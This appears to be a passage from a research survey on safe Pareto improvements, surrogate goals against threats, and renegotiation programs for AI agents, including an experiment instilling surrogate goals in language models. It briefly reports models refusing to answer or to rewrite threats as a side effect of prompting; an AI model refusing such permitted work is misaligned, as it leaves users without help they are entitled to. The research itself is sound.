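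Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling the surplus. The players commit to carry out an outcome with the highest total payoff, whatever the token result. They also issue a security that pays its holder the difference between that total and the total of the outcome the tokens represent. Payments among the players then give each of them exactly their payoff from the outcome the tokens represent. Before play, they sell the security to an outside bettor and split the price equally. Each player thus gains the same fixed amount in every outcome, so the strategic situation stays the same.

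In symmetric Chicken without Concede, every outcome except a collision has a total of 6, so payments between the players can't produce an SPI. A collision has a total of −18, which is 24 lower, so the security pays 24 if both players choose token Dare and nothing otherwise. If the bettor expects the mixed equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 to the bettor. If the bettor pays this price, each player receives 1/3, and the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total in the game. If both choose token Dare, they can swerve in reality and pay the bettor 12 each, which leaves each with the promised −9.

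The same scheme works in the capped split if the parties also have money and each values a unit of it as much as a unit of what they are dividing. The security pays 100 if both parties insist and 16.7 if both give way. In the mixed equilibrium, these outcomes have probabilities 1/12 and 1/2, so the security is worth about 16.7, which is the full amount the parties would lose on average.

An SPI of this kind exists in almost every game. Suppose the bettor thinks that every possible default outcome, and no other outcome, could happen, and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. Then the scheme fails only when every possible default outcome already has the highest total payoff in the game. If the bettor pays the full expected value, the players' expected total payoff under the bettor's beliefs reaches its maximum. Only the bettor has to assign probabilities to the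 outcomes.

The practical conditions are demanding. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to raise the price by making bad outcomes more likely. They also must not learn anything about each other from the price, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose keeping the proceeds in escrow until after play. The bettor must have no influence on the game, because the bettor in Chicken earns 24 if both players choose token Dare. If nobody is willing to bet, two groups playing unrelated games could swap their securities, so that each group receives the other's surplus.

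### How often random games allow an improvement

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in total. They drew every payoff independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they checked whether an SPI existed and calculated the largest expected gain in the players' total payoff, treating all possible default outcomes as equally likely.

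Their baseline commits both players to one fixed lottery over outcomes. This is an SPI only if the lottery is at least as good for both players as every possible default outcome. They also tested instructing representatives to play with artificial payoffs, including a version with duplicate actions, in which representatives can treat copies of the same action as different choices. Every method except the token games with payments produced an SPI in fewer than one game in eight.

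| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Fixed lottery with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |
| Artificial payoffs | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
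| Artificial payoffs with duplicate actions | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.048 |
| Artificial payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |

The average gains appear to include games without an SPI as zeros. If so, token games with payments add about 0.33 on average in the games where they work, compared with 0.58 for a fixed lottery. Payments thus make SPIs much more common, but the additional SPIs tend to bring smaller gains.

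Most of them also benefit only one player. In 33 percent of all games, token games with payments allow a gain for one player but never for the other. If we count only games in which both can gain, the method's lead over artificial payoffs with payments shrinks to about one percentage point. The existence theorem explains why. In a random game, exactly one outcome has the highest total. If it is a possible default outcome, it is often the best one for one player, and that player's other payoffs can then rise. The other player's payoff is usually in the middle, so nothing can change for that player.

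The results also depend on which actions the players can rule out. In the table, they drop an action only if another single action is always better. Under mixed dominance, they also drop an action if a lottery over other actions is always better. For example, suppose one action always pays 1, a second pays 4 or 0 depending on what the opponent does, and a third pays 0 or 4 in the same cases. A coin toss between the second and third pays 2 on average whatever the opponent does, so the players drop the first. Mixed dominance made SPIs more common under every method. The relative increase ranged from 11 percent for token games with payments (from 46.3 to 51.6 percent of games) to 54 percent for token games with money burning (from 10.6 to 16.4 percent). It could also have made SPIs less common, because dropping an action can remove the only bad outcome that an SPI could have improved.

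Random games are a reasonable way to compare methods, since every method is tested on the same games and nobody has picked examples that favour one of them. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the uniform distribution, because normally distributed payoffs gave similar results. But we can infer little from the percentages about how often real negotiations allow an SPI, because real disputes have a structure that independent random numbers lack. In the Demand Game, for example, every armed outcome has an unarmed counterpart, which almost never happens by chance. The experiment may therefore understate how useful artificial payoffs are when the parties have harmless substitutes for their threats.

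For payments, the bias may well go the other way. Two outcomes of a random game almost never have the same total payoff, whereas in many bargaining problems the parties divide a fixed amount. In the capped split, all the efficient divisions add up to 100 and both parties' payoffs vary across them, so payments between the parties cannot produce an SPI.

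## Surrogate goals

In the capped split, neither party sets out to hurt the other. A threatener, by contrast, says it will make disagreement worse for the target, usually at some cost to itself, to win a concession. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, both end up worse off than if there had been no threat. A surrogate goal is an added goal that an agent defends as firmly as its principal's real interests, so that threateners aim at it instead. If a threatener carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing it cares about.

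The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Baumann gave the first public account and coined the name in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In Baumann's example, the target wants money but cares even more about survival, which makes it vulnerable to death threats. The target therefore starts to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the target. The target may still pay, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere.

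Baumann thought people would find it hard to change their own goals like this, though outrage at flag burning may be a loose parallel. AI systems are better candidates, since their designers could include a surrogate goal from the start. Oesterheld and Conitzer later turned the idea into the general theory of SPIs, which also covers other changes to instructions. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

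### A threat game

This game adds numbers to an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026). Bob lets an AI agent run his business. Alice, a competitor, wants the business to leave a local market, which would cost Bob 10 units and gain Alice 10. She can threaten to spend 5 units on advertisements attacking the business, which would cost Bob 30. She can also threaten to burn 5 units of her own money, which would cost Bob nothing. If the agent refuses, she always carries out her threat.

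| What happens | Alice | Bob, if she threatened advertisements | Bob, if she threatened to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent concedes | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| The agent refuses | −5 | −30 | 0 |

If Alice makes no threat, both get 0.

Without a surrogate goal, the agent ignores threats to burn money, so Alice threatens to run advertisements. Suppose the agent gives in to these threats 60 percent of the time. It might refuse the rest of the time because it doubts that Alice is serious, or because an agent that always gave in would attract more threats. Alice's average payoff is 10 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 4, and Bob's is −10 × 0.6 − 30 × 0.4 = −18.

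Suppose that Bob gives the agent the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning money, and that the agent treats 5 units burned the same as 5 units spent on advertisements. It then gives in to either threat 60 percent of the time. If Alice threatens to burn money, she still gets 4 on average, but Bob gets −6. His average payoff is 12 higher because he no longer suffers the 30 units of harm in the 40 percent of cases where the agent refuses. He still loses 6 on average to extortion, which a surrogate goal does not prevent.

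### Caring too little or too much

Alice will threaten to burn money only if this works at least as well for her as threatening advertisements. If the agent gives in to a threat with probability *p*, the threat is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5 to her. The table shows what happens if the agent still gives in to the advertisement threat 60 percent of the time but responds differently to the burning threat.

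| Chance that the agent gives in to burning | Value of threatening to burn | What Alice threatens | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3.25 | Advertisements | −18 |
| 60% | 4 | Either | −18 or −6 |
| 65% | 4.75 | Burning | −6.5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | Burning | −9 |

The surrogate goal has no effect if the agent cares slightly too little about burning, but if the agent cares slightly too much, Bob loses a little and still gets nearly the whole benefit.

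If the agent cares far too much about the surrogate goal, Bob can end up worse off than with no surrogate goal. Suppose the agent would give in to the threat of advertisements only 30 percent of the time. Making that threat is worth −0.5 to Alice, so she doesn't make it and Bob gets 0. If the agent gives in to the threat of burning 40 percent of the time, making that threat is worth 1 to her, and Bob loses 4 on average. Baumann therefore recommends a goal that is as close as possible to "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive overall.

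Exact neutrality leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so she might still threaten advertisements. Bob can break the tie by making the agent slightly more likely to give in to threats of burning. He could instead make it less likely to give in to threats of advertisements, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this changes how the agent behaves towards a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. If the agent gave in to threats of advertisements only 55 percent of the time and Alice made such a threat anyway, Bob would get −19 instead of −18.

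The two threats must also cost Alice the same overall, so a surrogate goal works only against harm that the threatener has no other reason to cause. If the advertisements brought her 2 units of extra sales, their net cost would be 3, the threat would be worth 4.8, and burning money would be a poor substitute.

### Refusing, giving in or paying in advance

Bob has other ways to respond to the risk of threats. The table is based on the assumption that the agent would otherwise give in 60 percent of the time.

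| Bob's policy | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | −18 |
| Surrogate goal, and Alice switches | 4 | −6 |
| Always refuse, and Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuse, but Alice threatens advertisements anyway | −5 | −30 |
| Always give in | 10 | −10 |
| Pay Alice 5 in advance to make no threat | 5 | −5 |

Always refusing is best for Bob if it deters Alice and worst if it doesn't. It also makes Alice worse off than before, so it is not an SPI. Baumann warns that threateners may punish such a policy to discourage others from adopting it, and would aim the punishment at the target's real interests. A target could adopt a surrogate goal first and then a policy of refusal, so that threateners aim any punishment at the surrogate goal instead.

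Giving in more often, which amounts to lowering one's demands, protects Bob from the advertisements but makes him easier to exploit. With a surrogate goal, the agent holds out exactly as often as before.

Both of them do slightly better with the payment than with the surrogate goal, because Alice never burns any money. But Bob has to know roughly what to offer. If the agent would have given in only 30 percent of the time, Alice would not have made a threat, so Bob would be paying 5 for nothing. If it would have given in 90 percent of the time, Alice would expect 8.5 from a threat and turn down the offer. The surrogate goal doesn't require this estimate, which is the usual advantage of an SPI.

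In the Demand Game, both countries had to change their instructions together, whereas here only Bob changes his agent. Alice keeps her goals and switches threats because it is in her interest. This resembles a unilateral SPI, though Bob benefits only if Alice notices the change and believes it is real.

### Concession equivalence

An agent that really hated money being burned might behave oddly even when nobody was threatening anyone, for example by spending Bob's money on a campaign against artists who burn banknotes. Baumann chose the platinum sphere partly because such objects are very rare, and also suggested a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat.

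DiGiovanni goes further in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* and requires only a pattern of behaviour. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.25, Bob's agent responds to a threat to burn 4 units just as it would to a threat to spend 5 units on advertisements. The agent doesn't need to dislike burning money, and its other preferences can stay as they are.

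With α slightly above 1, Alice strictly prefers to threaten the surrogate. If burning 4.9 units has the same effect on the agent as spending 5 on advertisements, her average payoff rises from 4 to 4.04, and Bob's stays at −6. DiGiovanni calls this an approximate SPI, because Alice might raise her demands slightly now that carrying out a threat costs her a little less.

A larger α can compensate the threatener for the risk that the target is bluffing, but in Bob's case the compensation has to be surprisingly large. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent's commitment is fake, in which case it would never give in to burning. She expects it to give in 57 percent of the time, so threatening to burn 5 units is worth only 3.55 to her. To match the 4 she expects from advertisements, she must be able to get the same effect by burning at most about 3.95 units, which requires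 an α of about 1.27. If her doubt rises to 10 percent, α has to be about 1.64.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether developers could get language models to behave this way. The surrogate goal they gave the models was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money, and they wanted the models to respond equally to both kinds of threat (α = 1). They know of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or SPIs.

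They built 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In each one, the model has to choose between giving in to a threat and refusing. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an expensive entry in its business directory. The real threat is to spend a sum on spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same sum. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the model doesn't give in to everything.

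The researchers first had to create sensible default behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching the responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones. This made the methods testable, but it also means that the researchers partly created the defaults themselves.

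They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to treat the burning of a sum like spending the same sum on harming the user.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it used to respond to real ones.
- **Three steps.** A program (the "scaffolding") calls the model up to three times. The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the text with an ordinary threat of the same cost. It then responds to the rewritten text in a fresh conversation.
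- **Three steps with trained translation.** The program is the same, but the researchers fine-tune the model that does the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the final decision never receives the surrogate threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response must match the default. A model that identified the threat as a surrogate might refuse more often, because a surrogate threat poses no danger to the user.

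Fine-tuning was harder to set up, because the model has to learn to give in with the right probability. If a model gives in to a certain threat 20 percent of the time, the training examples for the matching surrogate threat should show it giving in 20 percent of the time. In one version, the researchers paired each surrogate threat with the model's own earlier responses to the real threat, including its written reasoning, which never mentioned burning money. This worked better than training on responses from the more powerful GPT-4.

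### What the experiment measured

The main measure compared how often the altered model gives in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gives in to the real one. It was the squared difference between these two probabilities, averaged over scenarios. Each probability was estimated from 20 responses, so the estimates could differ by chance even if the true probabilities were equal. If both true probabilities were 25 percent, for example, the raw squared difference would average about 0.019, equivalent to a gap of about 14 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, which is why some of the results are slightly negative. A true value of 0.001 would correspond to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

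They also checked whether each method changed behaviour it should have left alone. They used 1,216 further scenarios in which someone might burn money, deliberately or by accident, without making a threat, and standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness.

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and real threats | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
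| Responses to real threats | Changed | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Typical change when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Scores on standard ability tests | Large drop for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The simple prompt affected similar models very differently. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the ability tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores held up. But GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also kept the models from giving in to pointless threats more often, while the simple prompt had mixed results.

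Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is best overall. It matches the responses almost as well as fine-tuning and has fewer side effects, because a model that detects no surrogate threat handles the original text as usual. Training the translator separately did not change the overall conclusion.

On the main measure, it is less certain which of the top two methods is better than that both beat the simple prompt. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with that model the three-step method gave usable results in just 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite threats. The comparison is therefore largely between different models. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, so the error rates may not apply to current models. But the advantage of hiding the surrogate threat from the final decision doesn't depend on a particular model.

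Translating responses to real threats into responses to surrogate threats would be harder in real negotiations. A business can respond to hostile advertisements with its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat may also involve a third party that the surrogate threat does not. The experiment tested only the target's behaviour, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal.

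### Whether the threatener will believe it and switch

A target has reason to fake a surrogate goal. If Bob convinces Alice that his agent cares about burned money when it doesn't, she makes a threat that the agent will ignore. Alice therefore has reason to be sceptical. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that we usually learn what others value from what they spend effort on. A good surrogate goal should take almost no effort in ordinary life, so the agent's everyday behaviour gives Alice little evidence that the goal exists.

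The agent could spend some resources on the surrogate goal to prove that it is sincere, but this wastes part of the benefit. Baumann prefers transparency. Alice might be able to inspect an AI system or run a faithful simulation of it, which she could never do with a human target. The three-step program looks fairly easy to inspect, but Alice would still need proof that Bob uses it and can't switch it off. If Alice doesn't believe Bob, she threatens advertisements, and Bob is no worse off than by default as long as his agent still responds to these threats as before.

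A threatener who believes in the surrogate goal may still have private reasons to prefer to threaten the real one. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would harm it, for example by damaging its reputation. The target can respond by making the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten, but this weakens the target's bargaining position. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) covers the case where both sides are unsure but each knows how unsure the other is.

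The threat game illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose the agent gives in 30 percent of the time, and the advertisements cost Alice either 4 or 5 units, which only she knows. Without a surrogate goal, she makes no threat if they cost 5. If they cost 4, threatening advertisements is worth 0.2 to her, and Bob gets −24 on average. A surrogate goal that requires her to burn about 5 units changes nothing, because she would rather pay 4 for advertisements. If burning slightly less than 4 units is enough, she threatens to burn money whatever the advertisements would cost, and Bob gets −3 on average. The lower requirement is better for Bob if the chance that the advertisements cost 4 is above 1/8. Otherwise, it mostly invites threats that he would not have faced.

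Alice could also threaten to both run the advertisements and burn money, especially if she wants the threat to be as frightening as possible. She is more likely to do this if the surrogate goal is something like preventing one particular sphere, because she can't make that threat any bigger. Baumann suggests a goal without an upper limit, such as one where larger spheres are worse, so that a threatener can make a bigger threat without threatening the real goal. Threats to burn money can also be made bigger, until the threatener runs out of money.

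A threatener who faces several targets may have a further reason to threaten their real goals rather than their surrogate goals. A death threat against one person also puts pressure on that person's relatives. If the family members have all adopted different surrogate goals, no single surrogate threat affects the whole family, so the death threat may work better. They would need to coordinate on surrogate goals that overlap as much as their real goals do, and Baumann doesn't know how they could do this.

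### How surrogate goals change incentives

A surrogate threat may be easier to make than the real one for reasons other than money. Death threats are illegal almost everywhere, whereas threatening to make a platinum sphere probably isn't, so people who would never have threatened a life might threaten to make a sphere. The target can counter this by responding only to surrogate threats that are about as hard for the threatener to make as the real one, counting expense and legal and reputational risks. But that difficulty varies between threateners and over time. Baumann suggests using different surrogate goals in different circumstances, each about as easy to threaten as the real goal.

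An agent that truly cares about the surrogate goal may also want to get rid of it to avoid being threatened, or to protect it with a second surrogate goal. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to think the idea fails. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, but admits that it is unclear how best to build this in. The problem seems smaller for a concession-equivalent agent, which has no new goal to protect. Such an agent must still be unable to drop its policy when a threat arrives.

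A more serious difficulty is that once Alice has switched to burning money, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, since he would then lose nothing instead of 6 on average. Requiring the agent to treat both threats alike doesn't prevent this, because an agent that refuses everything also treats them alike. If Alice suspects that Bob has secretly made his agent tougher, she may insist on advertisements, which hurt Bob when his agent refuses. If Bob toughens his agent because he expects Alice to burn money, and Alice threatens advertisements because she expects a tough agent, Bob loses 30, compared with an average of 18 without surrogate goals.

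To avoid this, Bob has to commit not only to equal treatment but also to an agent that gives in as often as it would have if surrogate goals did not exist. The second commitment is much harder for Alice to check, because she can't observe a world without surrogate goals, and Bob may choose a more stubborn agent without consciously meaning to exploit her. A genuine surrogate goal helps in a way that a rule of equal treatment doesn't, because an agent that regards burned money as a loss of 30 has no reason to become tougher. Bob can therefore adopt the goal first and leave all later decisions about threats to the agent. Alice then needs to verify only the agent's goals and that Bob can no longer interfere.

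## Whether each party would choose a safe Pareto improvement

If every principal adopts an SPI, none of them does worse than under the default, but a principal might still choose not to adopt it. Aliceland's parliament might expect to do better by giving its commission a different instruction, or it might fear that Bobbesia will bargain harder once war is no longer a danger. The program equilibrium in the Demand Game doesn't remove these doubts, because each parliament may have to choose its instructions without knowing what the other will submit.

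### A gap in the justification

Caspar Oesterheld discusses a weakness of his own theory in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He and Conitzer compare an SPI with the default instructions, under which the representatives play the original game as well as they can. Their guarantee doesn't cover the many other instructions a principal can give.

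Suppose Aliceland's parliament expects the symmetric mixed equilibrium under the default. The default is then worth 0.75 to it, and the SPI is worth 1. It could also take a hard line by publicly ordering its commission to invade (DM) whatever happens. If it thinks Bobbesia would back down with probability 90 percent, the hard line is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The parliament would then prefer the hard line to the SPI, even though the SPI is better than the default.

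Aliceland can prefer the SPI to the default without assigning probabilities, because the SPI is at least as good in every case. It can't use the same principle to choose between the SPI and the hard line, because neither is better in every case. The hard line gives Aliceland 2 if Bobbesia backs down, while the SPI could give it 0.

The Center on Long-Term Risk restates the problem in terms of programs. An SPI transforms each program in an original set into one that is at least as good for everyone, but a program outside the set might be better still for one of the parties. One solution is to find a transformation that improves on any programs the parties might submit, including hard lines. For example, Aliceland could keep its hard line but add an offer to settle any war as a quarrel between leaders. If Bobbesia accepted the offer and still backed down 90 percent of the time, the hard line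 would be worth 1.9 instead of 1.5.

### Programs chosen under uncertainty

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé look for such a transformation. They use a program game in which both players submit their programs at the same time. Countries could approximate such programs with climate bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

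These players assign probabilities to what the other side will do, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's principals. In a subjective equilibrium, each player has a set of beliefs and a program that maximizes their expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs can be wrong, so two players can be in subjective equilibrium and still end up in conflict.

In the Scheduling Game, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

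| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player could submit an insisting program, which always chooses that player's favourite slot. A more flexible program chooses the other player's favourite slot if the other program is insisting, and its own player's favourite otherwise. For instance, player 2's flexible program chooses Slot 1 if player 1's program is "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise.

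Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit the flexible program with probability *q* and the insisting program otherwise. Insisting on Slot 1 is worth 3*q* to player 1, and no other program is worth more than 1, which player 1 can get by always choosing Slot 2. Insisting is therefore best if *q* is above 1/3. If player 2 has similar beliefs about player 1, both insist, the assistants choose different slots and nobody meets.

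The ability to read each other's programs made this worse. Each player insisted because the other's program might read the demand and give way. But a program that insists ignores what it reads, so neither gave way.

### How a renegotiation program works

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let each player keep whatever program they would have submitted as a default program and choose a renegotiation function for dealing with bad outcomes. The function assigns to every outcome one that is at least as good for both players, and in at least one case better for someone. In the Scheduling Game, the function could replace every failure to meet with a meeting in Slot 3. For two states about to fight over territory, it could replace the war with a lottery in which each state's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

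The combined program then takes these steps:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and stop.
2. If it is, work out the default outcome, which is what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to the default outcome and compare the results.
4. If the results are the same, play this player's part of the new outcome.
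5. If they differ, play this player's part of the default outcome.

If both players' default programs insist, the assistants fail to meet by default and each player gets 0. If both functions replace that outcome with Slot 3, each player gets 1 instead. If player 2's default program gives way, the assistants still meet in Slot 1 and player 1 still gets 3. As in the Demand Game, the procedure changes the outcome only when the demands are incompatible.

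When both players use the same renegotiation function, adding it to their default programs is a safe Pareto improvement, whether those programs are hard-line or moderate. So neither player does better under any pair of default programs than under the same pair with renegotiation added.

### Why a player would add the procedure

Each player still has to decide without knowing what the other will submit. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that adding the procedure never lowers a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. This assumption requires that, whenever the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other player's program responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default program inside it. The player's own default program must also respond to a renegotiation program as it would to the default inside that program.

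The proof compares a player's original program with the version that can renegotiate, against each program the other player might submit.

- If the other program can't renegotiate, the player's default program runs as before. By the no-punishment assumption, the other program also acts as before, so the payoff is the same.
- If the other program can renegotiate but its function picks a different outcome, both programs fall back on the default outcome. By the assumption, the payoff is again the same.
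- If both functions pick the same outcome, the player gets at least as much as before.

The new version is at least as good as the old one in every case, and therefore on average, whatever probabilities the player assigns to the cases. So for any subjective equilibrium in which at least one player doesn't renegotiate, there is another with the same beliefs in which both players renegotiate, with their old programs as defaults.

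For example, suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to give way or to insist with an offer of Slot 3. Insisting without the procedure is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to player 1. Insisting with the procedure and the same offer is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

The preference is only weak, because a player who is sure that the other will never pick the same outcome gains nothing from renegotiation. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate. Their result does not establish whether the two players will choose the same renegotiation function.

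### If the other side does punish

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé defend the no-punishment assumption by arguing that a player has no good reason to treat two programs differently when both treat that player the same. But in their own example, player 2's flexible program does treat two such programs differently. It chooses Slot 1 only if the text of player 1's program is exactly "always Slot 1". A renegotiation program with "always Slot 1" as its default has a different text, so player 2's program chooses Slot 2. Player 1's default still chooses Slot 1, so both players get 0.

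With the same fifty-fifty beliefs as before, insisting without the procedure is still worth 1.5 to player 1, but insisting with it is now worth only 0.5, because player 1 loses the 3 it would have got from the flexible program. This can happen even if nobody intended a punishment. Player 2 could prevent the loss by having the flexible program look for the default inside player 1's program, but player 1 has to decide without knowing whether player 2 has done this.

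Player 1 does not need certainty, though. Adding the procedure gains 1 if player 2 insists and offers the same improvement, and loses 3 if player 2 would have given way to plain insistence but does not give way to a renegotiation program. Adding it is therefore worthwhile if the first case is more than three times as likely as the second. The choice then depends on player 1's beliefs, whereas under the assumption the procedure is safe for any beliefs.

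Players might also punish renegotiation on purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that players may respond to coarse information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because they fear exploitation if they respond to finer details. A player who opts out of SPIs might then bargain harder against anyone who uses them, perhaps because a player who takes precautions against conflict seems to have more to lose from it.

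The Center defends the assumption by arguing that a player can refuse to offer an improvement to anyone who bargains harder against SPI users. The prospect of losing the offer should deter someone who wants the improvement, but a player who has already opted out has no offer to lose.

### When cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

Even if nobody punishes renegotiation, players may choose different default programs because they expect to renegotiate. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard. For example, people with insurance may take more risks because someone else will bear part of the cost.

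Suppose player 1 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that player 2 will insist on Slot 2 and a 20 percent chance that player 2 will give way. The table shows player 1's expected payoffs.

| Player 1's choice | No renegotiation | Failure to meet becomes Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insist on Slot 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Give way and choose Slot 2 | 1 | 1 |

Without renegotiation, player 1 gives way, so if player 2 insists, they meet in Slot 2 and player 2 gets 3. With renegotiation, player 1 insists as well, and they meet in Slot 3. Player 1 gets 1 either way, but renegotiation reduces player 2's payoff from 3 to 1.

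The SPI's guarantee holds, because Slot 3 is better for both players than the failure to meet that their default programs would have produced. But player 1 would not have submitted that default program if renegotiation had been impossible. Player 1 has a strong incentive to insist. If player 2 insists with probability *p*, player 1's expected payoff from insisting is 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*, which is more than 1 unless player 2 is certain to insist.

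Single combat, which the Center on Long-Term Risk gives as a historical precedent for SPIs, could have the same drawback. Kings who settle a quarrel through a fight between champions spare their armies, but they may start more quarrels because they risk only a champion.

### Two conditions on demands

A player who foresees moral hazard may take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two ways to make this condition precise, which it describes as provisional. Both require the SPI itself to leave each program's demands unchanged, as renegotiation does, but they differ in how they treat the choice of the original program.

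**Participation independence** requires a player to make the demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. **Foreknowledge independence** requires a player to make the demands it would have made if it had known, before choosing them, that the other side would not take part.

Player 1 in the last example satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Since the players submit their programs simultaneously, player 1 demands Slot 1 whether or not player 2 renegotiates. But if player 1 had known in advance that player 2 would not renegotiate, it would have dropped this demand.

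Participation independence is enough to make taking part worthwhile for player 2. Player 1 insists whether or not player 2 takes part, so if player 2 also insists, they get 1 by renegotiating and 0 by refusing. In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's simultaneous game, renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence.

But player 2 would still have been better off if player 1 had never heard of renegotiation. And if player 1 expects player 2 to renegotiate and player 2 doesn't, both insist and get 0, whereas without any SPI they would have met in Slot 2. A developer could cause such a conflict by giving an AI system the ability to renegotiate. Foreknowledge independence rules this out, because the system's demands would be the same as if it could not rely on the SPI.

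The Center leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The example suggests that it depends on the aim. Player 2 does not need it to decide whether to take part, but a developer who wants to be sure of doing no harm when the other side refuses has good reason to insist on it.

The condition is also hard to satisfy over a long period. Oesterheld imagines someone who will hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years and plans to use surrogate goals then. If they make bolder decisions in the meantime because they expect this protection, they violate it, even if the system later bargains exactly as it should.

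### Moving first

The results so far assume that the players choose their programs independently. If player 1 can commit first and show player 2 the program, a renegotiation offer may weaken player 1's position. Suppose player 1 commits to "always Slot 1". Player 2's best reply is Slot 1, so player 1 gets 3. If player 1 also offers Slot 3 after a clash, player 2 can insist on Slot 2, accept the offer and still get 1, so player 2 is indifferent between giving way and insisting. If Slot 3 were worth even slightly more than 1 to player 2, player 2 would insist, and player 1 would get 1 instead of 3.

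Player 1 therefore has a reason to leave out the offer, or to limit it to opponents who would have insisted anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports from unpublished work that the core argument for SPIs doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but it has not yet checked this precisely. It also suggests, more speculatively, that advanced AI systems could base their commitments on each other's commitments and on the beliefs and decision theory behind them.

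### Private information

Moving first can also reveal private information. Suppose player 2 doesn't know how much player 1 needs the meeting. If player 1 wouldn't mind missing it, a fallback would be of little use, so offering one may suggest that player 1 needs the meeting badly. Player 2 may then demand more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé avoid this problem by assuming that the players know each other's payoffs. They expect earlier work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on program games with private information could help extend their results.

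For surrogate goals, Baumann estimates how much bargaining power a target loses when it makes the surrogate more attractive to threaten. Suppose a threat costs the target *T* and the threatener *C* if the threatener carries it out, and α measures how credible it is, from 0 to 1. Without a deal, the two sides get −α*T* and −α*C*. If the target pays *R* to avoid the threat, their gains over disagreement are α*T* − *R* and α*C* + *R*. Under the Nash solution, the payment is

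*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2

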